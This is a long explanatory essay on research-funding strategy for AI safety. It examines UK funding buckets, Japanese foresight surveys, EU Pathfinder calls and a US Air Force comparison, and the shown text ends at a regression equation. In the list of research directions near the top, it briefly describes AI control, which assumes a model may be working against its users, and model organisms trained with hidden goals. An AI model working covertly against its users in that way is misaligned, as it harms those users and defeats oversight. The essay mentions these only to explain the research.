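# Can public funders pick winners in AI safety research?

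## What picking winners means in research funding

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, methods for looking inside a model, ways of assuring that a system stays within set limits, and alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. AI companies do much of this work themselves. Governments and charitable foundations pay for a good part of the rest, and each must decide how far to choose the research areas itself and how far to let researchers propose them.

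Choosing which research areas to fund is called "picking winners", usually as a criticism. In science policy, the phrase goes back to John Irvine and Ben Martin's 1984 book *Foresight in Science: Picking the Winners*, which looked at how governments in different countries made long-term decisions about science and technology. They used "foresight" as a counterpart to the "hindsight" studies that traced finished technologies back to the research behind them.

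### Why governments and foundations pay

A firm pays for research when it expects to earn more from the result than the work cost. Much valuable research doesn't meet that standard because most of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it, including competitors. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, argue that grants are the best instrument when both a finding is worth more to society than its discoverer can capture and nobody can specify the desired solution in advance. Public grants funded most of the research behind the leukaemia drug Gleevec before anyone had thought of such a treatment, and the drug went on to earn Novartis $4.65 billion in its peak year. A US National Science Foundation grant titled "concrete computational complexity" supported Ronald Rivest's work on the RSA cryptosystem, which later became a basis of secure internet commerce.

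Both conditions apply to AI safety, though unevenly. A company that publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model makes its rivals' products safer too, and the harm from an unsafe system may fall on people who never bought it. Firms therefore have reason to spend less on safety than the public would want. But customers will not pay for a model that ignores instructions, so companies spend heavily on that part of alignment without public support. The case for public money is strongest for research that would not improve any current product, or that might embarrass the company funding it. The second condition applies because nobody can yet specify what a full solution to alignment would look like.

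What researchers have instead is a set of research directions, families of projects that share a method or a theory of how to solve the problem. Five of them:

- Interpretability researchers try to work out, from the numbers inside a neural network, what the network is computing and why.
- Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on work too hard for people to check unaided, for example by having two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
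- AI control starts from the assumption that a model may be working against its users, and consists of monitoring and restrictions designed to prevent serious damage anyway.
- Researchers who build "model organisms" deliberately train a flaw, such as a hidden goal, into a model so that they can study how it arises and whether a remedy removes it.
- Formal approaches aim at mathematical proof that a system will stay within a written specification.

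These approaches depend on different assumptions. Control is most useful if the other four don't produce results in time, and proof is most useful if someone can write a specification that covers the dangers that matter.

### Four decisions under one name

"Picking winners" can mean any of four funding decisions: which area to support, which project within it, which people, or whether to continue once results come in. A funder who makes one of these decisions well may not make the others well.

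Alzheimer's research illustrates the difference between choosing projects and choosing areas. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) relies largely on projects that applicants propose. Azoulay and Li report that for many years its Alzheimer's money went mainly to one theory, that clumps of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid kill neurons, to the detriment of work on inflammation, oxidative stress and another protein, tau. Drug candidates based on amyloid failed repeatedly, and the ones that have since reached patients slow the decline only modestly. Each funded project may have been sound on its own terms, but together they covered too narrow a range of areas. This can happen without any official choosing to favor one area, because reviewers score the proposals one at a time.

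The main funding methods differ in who takes each decision.

| Method | Area | Project | People | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Applicants | Applicants propose, outside reviewers rank | Reviewers, together with the project | Reviewers, if the researcher applies again |
| Specified call | Funder | Applicants propose, outside reviewers rank | Reviewers, together with the project | Reviewers, if the researcher applies again |
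| Managed portfolio | Programme manager, with the agency's approval | Programme manager | Programme manager | Programme manager, during the project |
| Challenge prize | Sponsor, by stating a goal | Competitors | Nobody in advance | Each competitor, at its own expense |

A programme manager here is a technical expert whom the funder hires for a few years to design and run a programme. The model comes from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues) treats the manager's authority to design programmes, select projects and actively manage them as a defining element of the model. *ARPA* (Fuchs, 2019) compares DARPA with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute on a grid, with the origin of ideas on one axis and control over their execution on the other. The institute picks people, funds them for five years, and lets them change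 direction.

Real funders combine features from different rows of the table. The NIH also issues calls on neglected topics. At ARPA-E, the energy department's version of DARPA, a proposed programme has to withstand criticism from other programme directors and outside experts before it opens.

Azoulay and Li say a funder should choose the area when it knows what output it wants and can specify it. DARPA often can, because its parent department will buy the product, but the NIH mostly cannot, because decades may separate a study from a treatment. AI safety has funders in both positions. A government institute that needs a test for whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a customer that can specify what it wants. A foundation that wants future systems to be trustworthy has an aim but no specified output, and its choice among the five directions above depends on a theory of which will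 work.

### The argument in Britain

The phrase "picking winners" is in the news again because of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. UKRI's *2026 budget allocations* (2026) divides most of its money from April 2026 into three "buckets": curiosity-driven research, government and societal priorities, and support for innovative companies. A fourth bucket pays for the facilities and skills that support them. Of the 2026/27 money divided among the first three, curiosity-driven research gets 50.6% (£3.65 billion), government and societal priorities 26.7%, and innovative companies 22.7%, according to a UKRI diagram (2026). Where several research councils share an interest in a field, as with AI, one UKRI-wide programme will replace their separate ones. Spending on AI research is due to reach almost £400 million a year by 2030, according to Times Higher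 Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025).

Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, wrote in his *Open letter from Ian Chapman to research and innovation community* that the government had told the funder to "focus and do fewer things better". He also wrote that about half of the funding was for curiosity-driven research, the same share as in past years. If so, the change is in who chooses the research areas for the other half. Richard Jones, a physicist and innovation scholar at Manchester, sees a large shift there. He called the new system "a much more hands-on, state-led approach" in the Times Higher Education article *Will UKRI’s funding buckets shore up UK research’s sandcastle?*

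Robert Sorrell, a former BP executive who chairs the Campaign for Science and Engineering, defends the practice in *Stop whispering about picking winners*. He argues that everyone in research already picks winners, and that the problem is doing so covertly and inconsistently. He would ask whether Britain can be distinctive in an area, whether it can compete, and whether it must have the capability regardless. He would not let ministers set the detailed research agenda, because that would breach the Haldane principle, the British convention that researchers, not politicians, decide which projects deserve funding. The Conservative opposition wants to go further in setting priorities, as shown by the Times Higher Education headline *Haldane won’t stop us defunding ‘bizarre’ research, Tories say* (2026).

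The loudest complaints come from physicists and astronomers, who warn of a "spiral of decline" (*UKRI's 'move fast and break things' attitude 'damaging system'*, Times Higher Education, 2026). Their case is a poor guide to whether picking areas works, because the council that funds them has to cut its annual costs by £162 million by 2029/30. Chapman attributes this to energy prices, exchange rates and overrunning projects, which are separate from the buckets. Sorrell's tests are also of limited use for AI safety, because they measure national advantage and a method that makes AI systems safer is worth having whichever country finds it. More importantly, neither side in Britain has offered a comparison of results.

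### What would count as beating open competition

Such a comparison needs equal funding on both sides, similar applicant pools, and an outcome measure that both sides accept before they see the results.

The money has to include the cost of running the scheme, since a programme manager's salary could have paid for more grants. The pool of applicants matters because a call on a named topic draws different people from an open one, so a difference in results may come from who applied. Most arguments stall over which outcome to measure, because supporters of open calls tend to count citations and supporters of specified calls tend to count technology in use. For AI safety, both sides might agree to measure whether developers adopt a method, or whether it finds flaws that someone else has planted in a model. The US Air Force came fairly close to a test of this kind when it ran open and specified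 competitions for small firms side by side.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, applied the same logic to a smaller question. Some funders let a single reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject, and Wang asked whether a lone enthusiast spots something the average score misses. Wang ranked 10,625 submissions rejected by ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2024 by several rules. Each rule got the same number of places, and Wang compared the later citations of the papers each would have chosen, with a lottery as the benchmark. When the extra places came to 10% of the year's accepted papers, ranking by average score beat ranking by lone support by 7.75 percentile points. Lone support did about as well as the lottery. Citations are a limited measure of value, and Wang could verify them for only 69.8% of the eligible rejections,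 but the design is right because it compares specific rules that choose the same number of papers from the same pool.

It also separates choosing good work from helping it succeed, which most evaluations mix up. Every paper in the pool had been rejected, so a good later record could not be the result of acceptance. When a project does well after being funded, funders usually cannot tell whether they chose a good project or their money made it good.

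A funder might have to choose between two proposals. The first would produce results worth 10 with the grant and 9 without it, because another funder would step in. The second would produce 6 with the grant and nothing without it. A funder that wants an impressive list of grantees should choose the first, but the second is better for changing what gets discovered, because the grant adds 6 instead of 1. Azoulay and Li cite a study of US energy department awards to small firms, which found that an early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later venture capital. This is evidence that the money had an effect, but it doesn't show that the judges chose well, because the awards could have had the same effect on firms picked at random.

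In *Making Our Own Luck*, Kris Willis, a former NIH official, and collaborators looked for bursts of new and quickly influential papers in the biomedical literature. By their own count, 17 of the 18 topics that showed this signal from 1994 to 1997 led to a breakthrough. Even if the count is right, extra money might have added little, because the signal appears once scientists have already flocked to a topic and the breakthroughs happened without any special programme. Willis therefore proposes an experiment: take about 30 such topics, fund a random half of them at some $300 million a year, and compare the halves after five and ten years. This would show whether extra funding for a promising research area causes more breakthroughs.

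### How much selection can gain

One formula puts all these methods on a common scale. Suppose a funder scores every project in a pool. Let r be the predictive validity of the scores, meaning their correlation with the projects' eventual value, and let σ be the standard deviation of that value across the pool. A project that scores one standard deviation above the mean will then, on average, turn out r × σ more valuable than the mean. If the funded projects score i standard deviations above the mean on average, the expected gain over drawing projects from a hat is

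expected gain = r × i × σ

The value of i depends on how selective the funder is. It is about 0.8 when funding the top half of a large pool, 1.75 for the top 10% and 2.67 for the top 1%. With r = 0.2, a modest correlation, funding the top 10% gains about 0.35σ. Funding only the top 1% raises the gain to 0.53σ but requires ten times as many applications per award. Doubling r to 0.4 while still funding the top 10% raises it to 0.70σ, so this improvement in judgement helps more than the tenfold increase in competition.

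The same calculation works for the other decisions. A funder that backs the most promising of five research directions has an i of only about 1.16, because there are few to choose from, and at r = 0.2 it gains 0.23σ, where σ is the spread in value between directions. Choosing the direction still matters most if directions differ in value much more than the projects within them do, but nobody has a good estimate of either spread for alignment. Early results should raise r when a funder decides whether to continue its support, which is why venture capitalists invest in stages.

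It is hard to estimate r because funders have scores for every application but outcomes mostly for the ones they funded. The usual studies therefore leave out the lowest-scoring applications. The limited evidence on reviewers' scores is mixed.

The formula also assumes that project values follow a normal distribution, but research returns are far more skewed. A few projects produce most of the value and many produce almost none. A 2011 study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, which Azoulay and Li describe, compared Howard Hughes investigators with similar scientists on ordinary NIH grants. The Howard Hughes investigators, who had more freedom, produced very highly cited papers at a higher rate, but also more papers that hardly anyone cites.

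A hypothetical pool of projects illustrates the difference. If the logarithm of project value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the best 1% of projects hold about 37% of the total value, and the median project is worth about a seventh of the average one. Even if scores correlate at only 0.2 with the logarithm of value, funding the top-scoring 10% yields nearly twice the average value of a random draw. But most of the gain comes from a few projects that any one round will probably miss. With 100 applicants and ten awards, the best project has about a one in five chance of being funded, compared with one in ten in a lottery. A funder could therefore use the better rule for years without a major success, while another with a worse rule gets credit for one lucky grant.

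## How foresight exercises choose research areas, and how often they are right

A funder that chooses research areas before any proposals arrive has to compare fields whose results don't exist yet. Many governments do this through foresight, an organised attempt to guide present decisions by judging which technologies or problems will matter. In a Delphi survey, experts rate a fixed list of possible developments over two or more rounds. In a horizon scan, a smaller group looks for developments that few people have noticed. Japan has run Delphi surveys about every five years since 1971 and has checked the early ones, so it has the longest record of how such judgements turn out. The European Union is a better example of how foresight shapes a research budget.

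### How a Delphi survey works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method with the US Air Force in the 1950s. *Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation* (Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo and Ilevbare, 2023) describes the method's main features as a structured questionnaire, anonymous answers, and repeated rounds in which participants see how the others replied.

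Japan's sixth foresight survey, from 1996, is typical of large ones. *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making* (Yoda, 2010) describes how a steering committee of 14 experts divided science and technology into 14 fields. In each field, a panel of about five to ten specialists wrote "topics", short statements of what researchers might achieve within 30 years. The panels wrote 1,072 topics in total and also chose whom to survey. The organisers sent the first questionnaire to 4,868 experts, and 4,220 replied. For each topic, respondents rated its importance, estimated when it would be achieved, compared Japan's position with that of other regions, and named the government measures it would need and the harm it might do.

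In the second round, the organisers showed respondents a summary of the first and asked them again. This time 3,586 replied. Some people move towards the majority view when they see it, so the answers draw closer together. The published forecast is the median year, usually shown with the range that covers the middle half of the answers.

To see the effect of this convergence, suppose five experts expect a technology in 2000, 2012, 2015, 2018 and 2030. After seeing a summary of the answers, the most optimistic expert moves to 2010 and the most pessimistic to 2020. The median stays at 2015, but the spread shrinks from 30 years to ten. The group looks much more certain, although its members have learned only what the others think. If the expert who first said 2000 had seen promising unpublished work, the revision has removed the most useful answer from the survey.

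The choice of experts can bias the result. Organisers often use a "snowball", in which a few experts nominate others, who may nominate more. Dannemand Andersen and colleagues warn that the final group may be biased and that experts are known to be over-optimistic, and they recommend mixing backgrounds and kinds of expertise. Such a mix would be hard to achieve in alignment research because the field is small. A snowball that started with a few interpretability researchers could easily end with a panel that rates interpretability highly.

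South Korea's latest exercise followed the same pattern. Its organisers listed 241 future technologies and asked experts to judge each one's importance, likely date and need for government policy. The first round had 2,147 experts and the second had 1,617. In principle, a ministry can then fund the topics that score high on importance and that won't happen without public help. Japan's timetable often made this difficult. The government adopted its first five-year science plan in July 1996, five months before the second round of the sixth survey. The second round of the seventh survey came only three months before the next plan. The eighth was the first of these surveys to finish well ahead of the plan it was supposed to inform.

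### How a horizon scan works

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a series of scans in 2022 and 2023 for the European Innovation Council (EIC). The EIC is the EU's main funder of new technology between basic science and the market, with a budget of about €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. The scans covered six fields, including space, quantum technology and construction, whose programme managers had recently joined the EIC. The centre's *Scanning Deep Tech Horizons* (2023) describes the procedure.

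The organisers first collected "signals", meaning concrete signs of something new, such as a paper, a patent or a prototype. Experts sent in 426. Software found another 611 by searching patents, scientific publications and proposals the EIC had funded or rejected, using keywords from the programme managers. It looked for sudden rises in the number of publications or patents on a subject, much as Willis looked for bursts of papers in biomedicine. The organisers then removed unclear signals, merged those that overlapped, and grouped the rest into themes.

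More than 150 experts took part in eight three-hour online workshops. They discussed the signals in groups of about five to eight, and each group voted for up to ten. All the participants in each workshop then combined the groups' lists and voted again. This produced a short list of priorities for each field. The organisers particularly wanted topics for the EIC's next specified calls.

The second space workshop started with 205 signals and lasted only three hours, which left less than a minute per signal, although participants had received a filtered list in advance. Some of the roughly 50 resulting priorities were specific, such as reusable rocket components. Others, such as "energy efficiency", were already known to everyone in the field, and one quantum priority was Europe's weakness in private and public funding.

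The Joint Research Centre describes horizon scanning as exploration rather than prediction, so nobody can score these lists the way Japan has scored its surveys. A fair test would be whether a scan finds promising subjects before other funders do. A scan compiled from other scans seems unlikely to do that. The centre's *Eyes on the Future* (2024), also written to help the EIC set funding priorities, drew 30 signals from reports that other organisations had already published.

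### Japan's record

During the ninth survey, in 2009, twelve expert panels reviewed the topics from the first five surveys and marked each as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% were fully or partly realised. Most of these were only partly realised, though supporters of foresight often cite the 70% figure. A Japanese study of the realisation rates, *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, reports assessments made about 20 years after each survey.

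| Survey | Topics | Assessed in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of topics fully realised fell with every survey, from 28% to 10%. The questions also got harder, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Japan's experts got worse at forecasting. According to the same study, topics about the spread of a technology through society rose from 19% of the first survey to 27% of the fifth. Assessors find these hard to judge and tend to call them partly realised. More importantly, topics that respondents expected to be realised relatively soon fell from 24% of the first survey to less than 2% of the fifth.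 Yokoo found that topics with early forecast dates came true more often, so a list with almost none of them should have fewer full successes after 20 years, however good the experts are.

The assessments also differ. In 1994 assessors judged 84% of the second survey's topics fully or partly realised. In 2004 another set of panels put the figure at 68%, according to Yoda. Technologies rarely become unrealised, so the panels must have applied different standards or counted the topics differently. This 16-point gap is a reason not to read much into small differences in the table.

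The latest check is 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2022), commissioned by Japan's science policy institute. It covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys and again found about 70% fully or partly realised. Its procedure was better than before, because assessors first looked for public evidence such as press releases and news articles, then put unclear cases to a network of experts. But it isn't a fresh test of the fifth survey, because it included only the topics from that survey that the 2009 panels had judged unrealised. Topics already judged realised were not rechecked, so the new assessment could only raise that survey's realisation rate.

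The failures are more informative than the overall rate. Topics in health, the environment and security did relatively well, while those in transport and energy did badly. In health and medicine, technical problems accounted for more than 75% of the failures. In computing and communications, topics often failed because something else had replaced them. In 1992, for example, experts expected a worldwide network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004, but by then the internet had taken its place. Replacement is probably the more relevant danger for AI safety research. A method for inspecting one kind of AI model may work as its inventors hoped and still be useless because developers have moved on to another kind.

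### What a 70% rate leaves out

The rate covers only topics that someone thought to list. A panel could reach 100% by listing topics that were easy to predict, even if it missed every important development, and Yokoo concedes that the surveys may have left out important technologies. The rate also has no baseline, because nobody has reported how well a simple rule or a group of well-informed students would have done with the same topics.

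Vaguely worded forecasts are easier to count as successes. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the fifth survey that assessors considered realised more than five years early, but all 13 were only partly realised. One was the development of artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, forecast for 2017 and already "partially realized" at the end of 2009. Another was the clarification of the link between thought and the activity of neurons. It is hard to think of evidence that would have proved either forecast wrong. In the 2022 check, "partly realised" explicitly included topics that were unclearly defined but had come about to some degree.

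The assessors also didn't compare the forecast dates with the actual ones, since it is often difficult to establish the exact year a forecast came true. But the date matters a great deal to a funder. The second survey forecast a way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body for 1993. Later surveys moved the date to around 2000, then to 2007 or 2011, and the ninth moved it to 2023, each time about 15 years ahead. A funder who relied on any of these dates would have planned for a treatment that didn't arrive.

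Forecasts for livestock cloning were wrong in the other direction, putting it too late. In the sixth survey, which is not among the five behind the 70% figure, experts forecast that cloning farm animals from ordinary body cells would become possible in 2015. Dolly the sheep had already been born in July 1996 when respondents filled in the second questionnaire that December, but scientists in Scotland did not announce her until February 1997. The experts of 1971 had done better, forecasting 2000 for a similar technique in laboratory animals. Yokoo blames the use of the median, which hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

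Cloning was an extreme case of a wider problem in biology, where advances often came sooner than experts forecast. Of 46 life-science topics in the fifth survey with forecast dates after 2010, assessors judged 29 at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics came early. Yokoo suspects that experts habitually assume advances in biology will take a long time. AI safety may be more like biology than energy in this respect, because progress in AI has also come in jumps.

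The fifth survey also included a failed forecast closely related to AI safety. Its experts expected that by 2009 better verification would allow programmers to develop large programs quickly and eliminate their errors. Verification means checking, by mathematical proof or other systematic means, that a program does what its designers specified. The 2009 panels judged that this had not happened and gave technical difficulty as the reason. Research that tries to prove AI systems safe rests on a similar hope. That hope may still be right, but specialists in the survey expected it to be fulfilled much too soon. The forecast's wording also matters, since better checking of small, critical programs would not have fulfilled a prediction about large ones.

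Finally, some topics may have succeeded because they were on the list. Yoda describes a common argument among people who study Japanese foresight that the survey produces agreement on promising topics, money and researchers move towards them, and the topics then succeed. One scholar credits the surveys with helping to keep research on earthquakes and solar cells going. Funders may be happy with self-fulfilling forecasts, but they can't learn from them whether another list would have worked just as well.

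Self-fulfilment inflates the Japanese rate only to the extent that people followed the surveys. Yoda questioned 561 people who had taken part in five foresight exercises between 1996 and 2007. Of those from the sixth survey, 11% thought it had a strong or moderately strong impact on policy, and more than 40% thought the impact was weak or moderately weak. Across the exercises, almost 80% considered the impact insufficient. Yoda worked at the institute that ran the surveys and so had little reason to play down their influence. If the participants are right, the surveys had little effect on the choice of research areas. Self-fulfilment would then explain only part of the 70%, though companies may have used the results too.

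Even with perfect forecasts, a funder would not know how much its money would add. The Japanese questionnaires included a question about which government measures a topic needed, but the later assessments covered only whether the topic had come about. They therefore can't show whether following the survey would have changed what Japan discovered.

### From foresight to a budget

The European Innovation Council (EIC) funds early research towards new technologies through its Pathfinder programme, which runs two competitions in parallel. Pathfinder Open accepts proposals in any field, while Pathfinder Challenges is limited to a handful of set topics each year. The EIC's *EIC awards €118 million to 30 breakthrough research projects* (2026) states that programme managers had a central role in defining the topics. The figures for both competitions come from Hallantie's *EIC Pathfinder 2026* (2026),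 except for the final 2025 Challenges result, which the EIC published later. The success rate in the table is the share of eligible proposals that were funded.

| Year | Open: eligible proposals | Open: funded | Open: success rate | Open: € million | Challenges: eligible proposals | Challenges: funded | Challenges: success rate | Challenges: € million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 868 | 60 | 6.9% | 183.1 | 403 | 42 | 10.4% | 146.9 |
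| 2022 | 858 | 66 | 7.7% | 206.5 | 436 | 49 | 11.2% | 182.7 |
| 2023 | 783 | 62 | 7.9% | 186.9 | 365 | 46 | 12.6% | 168.2 |
| 2024 | 1,110 | 45 | 4.1% | 137.3 | 401 | 32 | 8.0% | 119.6 |
| 2025 | 2,069 | 44 | 2.1% | 140.7 | 647 | 30 | 4.6% | about 118 |
| Total | 5,688 | 277 | 4.9% | 854.5 | 2,252 | 199 | 8.8% | about 735 |

Over the five years, the EIC put about 46% of this money into areas it had chosen. Applicants to Challenges were nearly twice as likely to succeed as other applicants, and their grants averaged €3.7 million, compared with €3.1 million for the others.

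Open could therefore be more selective, but by the formula for the gain from selection, this improves the average funded project only slightly. If the applicants to both competitions were equally good and reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.2 with later value, funding 4.9% of proposals instead of 8.8% would make the average funded project better by about 0.05 standard deviations. The EIC could make up for that by choosing areas only slightly more valuable than those applicants choose for themselves. Its areas could just as easily be slightly less valuable, and we can't tell which from the success rates.

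The difference in competition between Open and Challenges is also disappearing. In 2026 Open received 2,103 proposals asking for more than €8.2 billion from a budget of €166 million (European Innovation Council, *EIC Pathfinder Open 2026 call continues to attract strong interest*, 2026). The EIC chose 43 of them, or about 2% (Mugur, *EIC Pathfinder Open 2026*, 2026). The 2026 Challenges drew a record 1,138 proposals (Mugur, *EIC Pathfinder Challenges 2026*, 2026). Their €96 million budget would pay for about 24 grants of €4 million, so their success rate should also be about 2%.

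Within Challenges, the chance of success depends a good deal on the topic. The European Innovation Council's *Strong participation in 2025 EIC Pathfinder Challenges call* (2025) reports that 247 of that year's 667 proposals were on making fuels and chemicals from waste, and 93 were on teams of construction robots. The EIC planned to give the four topics roughly equal money. With seven or eight grants each, about 3% of the waste proposals would succeed and about 8% of the robot proposals. When a funder fixes each area's share in advance, it may reject better work in a popular area than it funds in an unpopular one. The equal split makes sense only if the EIC has good grounds for wanting more robot research than researchers were offering.

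In the 2023 horizon scan, the construction workshop put digital fabrication and robotic construction at the top of its list, and two years later robots on building sites became a funded Challenge. The scan may not have been the reason, because the programme manager for construction took part in it and might have picked the topic anyway. The Joint Research Centre itself recommended that future scans be timed to fit better with the drafting of the Challenges.

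One of the three 2026 Challenges, DeepRAP ("deep reasoning, abstraction and planning"), concerns trustworthy AI. It has €32 million, enough for about eight projects. Applicants have to go beyond current deep learning and reinforcement learning, the methods behind today's leading AI systems, for example by combining neural networks with symbolic logic. The EIC expects more capable models and provable mechanisms for explainability, security, fairness and compliance with ethical and legal standards, all working together in a laboratory system.

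This is a narrow bet as AI safety funding. Part of the money will go towards making AI better at reasoning and planning, which isn't safety research. The rest depends on a theory that trustworthy AI needs a different technical foundation. The grants could matter a lot if the theory is right, since few other funders may be backing it. But mechanisms built for another design may be of little use if developers keep training neural networks much as they do now. The call is also slow. Hallantie presented the topic in January 2026, applications closed on 28 October, and the EIC expects to sign grants within eight months of that, so work may not start until mid-2027.

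Nobody seems to have published a comparison of what Open and Challenges projects produced. The European Innovation Council's *Scaling Deep Tech in Europe* (2025) counts more than 1,350 innovations and over 100 start-ups that exist or are being set up, but these totals include projects from before 2021 and combine Pathfinder with Transition, a programme that helps researchers turn results into products. Many of the projects in the table are also too recent to judge fairly.

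Several differences between Open and Challenges would complicate a comparison. Open projects need at least three partners in three countries, while a single organisation can apply to a Challenge. In Open, reviewers score and rank the proposals. In Challenges, a committee that includes programme managers takes the proposals that score above a threshold and chooses a set that fits together, so a proposal can lose to one with a lower score. The programme manager then stays involved during the research. If Challenges projects did better, the reason could be the areas, the applicants, the way the committee combined projects, or the later management. The EIC could still learn something by following the rejected applicants in both competitions, since it has their scores.

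### The Human Brain Project

The EU has also committed far more money to a single idea. In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project from six finalists as one of two "flagships", each planned to cost about €1 billion over ten years. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led it, wanted to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer. In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening a boycott, after the leaders dropped from the core of the project cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour.

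A mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of Germany's Jülich research centre, reported in March 2015 and agreed with much of the criticism. It recommended new management and the return of cognitive neuroscience, and found that both the project's leaders and the Commission had raised unrealistic expectations. The project then focused increasingly on shared databases and computing tools for brain research. It had not simulated a human brain by the time it ended in September 2023, at a total cost of about €600 million.

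The tools may well be worth having, and few would dispute that the brain is worth studying. If the committee was right, the Commission's mistake was to tie a good area to one theory of how to study it and one group of leaders before cheaper work had tested either. The original competition did not prevent this, because it compared whole consortia, each with its own theory. An alignment funder would take the same kind of risk if it put most of a ten-year budget into, for example, interpretability under a single team. By comparison, a Pathfinder Challenge divides about €30 million for an area among seven or eight projects, some of which the programme manager may have chosen because they compete.

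### What foresight does besides predict

Irvine and Martin, who studied Japan's surveys in the early 1980s, thought the main benefit came from the process rather than the forecasts. The surveys made researchers, companies and officials think about the longer term together every few years. Many practitioners say the same today. This view suits them because their forecasts are hard to check, so the evidence for it deserves as much scrutiny as the 70% figure.

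The most detailed evidence comes from a joint research programme between European countries and Russia. For the first call for projects, the funding agencies agreed on topics by e-mail. For the second, in 2014, organisers used a Delphi survey and workshops in which European and Russian scientists voted on topics. They dropped any topic that only one side had voted for. Haegeman, Spiesberger and Könnölä (2017) compared the two calls in *Evaluating foresight in transnational research programming*. The number of participating funders rose from 18 to 21, and the budget from €7 million to €13.5 million. The second call funded 45 projects, up from 31, and the success rate rose from 17% to 24%, with about 180 proposals each time. The foresight work cost around €400,000, about 3% of the second call's budget.

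The higher success rate mostly reflects the extra money, as Haegeman and colleagues partly acknowledge, and doesn't show that the topics were better. There is also some evidence that the exercise built trust. A Russian funder joined because it could see how the organisers had set the priorities, and agencies found the topics easier to defend at home. The survey may also have attracted applicants, since 65 of its participants later led teams that applied. But everyone who wrote the evaluation had helped to design or run the foresight exercise. They relied on ten interviews and a questionnaire that 42% of recipients answered, and had no similar programme without foresight for comparison. Politics also limited the network, as the EU suspended research cooperation with Russia in 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

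The rule that removed topics with support from only one side helped the funders work together, but it would also have removed a good idea that only the Russians, or only the Europeans, had recognised. Delphi surveys lose minority opinions in much the same way. This may be acceptable when the aim is to get a dozen agencies to pay into one fund. It is a bigger problem in a field like alignment, where researchers disagree about which approach could work at all and the right one might have few supporters.

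The gains are harder to find in Japan. Yoda's respondents rated the surveys' help with research priorities and long-term policy somewhat higher than their other effects, but still only slightly above the middle of a five-point scale. A panel member from the eighth survey told Yoda that Delphi "is a dictionary-like document, and does not lead to policy directly". A separate survey covered 175 buyers of a foresight report, mostly companies that wanted an overview of trends, and about 60% found the report valuable for their own research strategy.

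The European exercise had an advantage over the Japanese surveys because the agencies that would fund the research helped choose the topics, and they needed topics for a funding call. Japan's organisers gave their report to a government that had no duty to use it. When Yoda asked why the impact was so low, fewer than 5% of respondents blamed the method, while about half or more blamed a lack of government effort. One panel member from the seventh survey said that the organisations that make strategy should run the survey themselves, or at least work closely with whoever does.

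## Specified calls compared with open calls

Unlike the European Innovation Council, the US Air Force has data that allow a comparison of open and specified calls. It ran both kinds of competition for small firms side by side, used one review process for both, and kept the scores of the firms it turned down. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) uses those records to compare how much each kind of award helped the winners. The study provides the most direct evidence on whether a funder should name the technology it wants, although one co-author, Jason Rathje, worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in its reform succeeding.

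### Two competitions with one review process

Both competitions belonged to Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a programme that Congress authorised in 1982 to support small technology firms. In the specified competition, the Air Force described a narrow technical need and invited firms to meet it. One topic asked for an affordable, durable coating that conducts electricity and could replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. Policymakers worried that too much SBIR money went to "SBIR mills", firms that lived on repeat awards and sold little to the armed forces or anyone else. In May 2018 the Air Force added an open competition, held three times a year, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the service might need.

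Government experts scored the proposals in both competitions on the same three criteria: the technology, the team and the prospects for selling the result. They worked independently, and some scored for both. The Air Force added up the scores and funded proposals from the highest total down until the money ran out.

A specified award was worth about $150,000 over nine months, and an open one about $50,000 over three. Specified topics drew an average of 14 proposals each, of which about one in six won funding. Open rounds drew an average of 275, of which nearly half won funding. If money were all that mattered, the specified awards should have had the larger effect.

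### How a regression discontinuity works

Winners of any competition tend to do better afterwards than losers, partly because they were better to begin with. A regression discontinuity reduces this problem by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff. Suppose the Air Force has money for three awards on a topic, and the top five proposals score 85, 79, 75, 74 and 70. The firm with 75 gets an award and the firm with 74 doesn't, but a different reviewer could easily have reversed them, so the choice between the two is almost random. If narrow winners then do better than narrow losers across many topics, the award probably caused the difference.

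Scores and cutoffs varied between topics, so Howell and colleagues converted the scores into ranks that start at the cutoff. The lowest-scoring winner has rank 1 and the next one up has rank 2, while the highest-scoring loser has rank −1. Their main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Of these, 1,227 were in specified topics and 1,056 in open ones. They followed the firms until January 2023 and estimated this equation:

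Y = α + β₁A + β₂(A × O) + γ₁R⁺ + γ₂(R⁺ × O) + γ₃R⁻ + γ₄(R⁻ × O) + δS + θX + τ + ε

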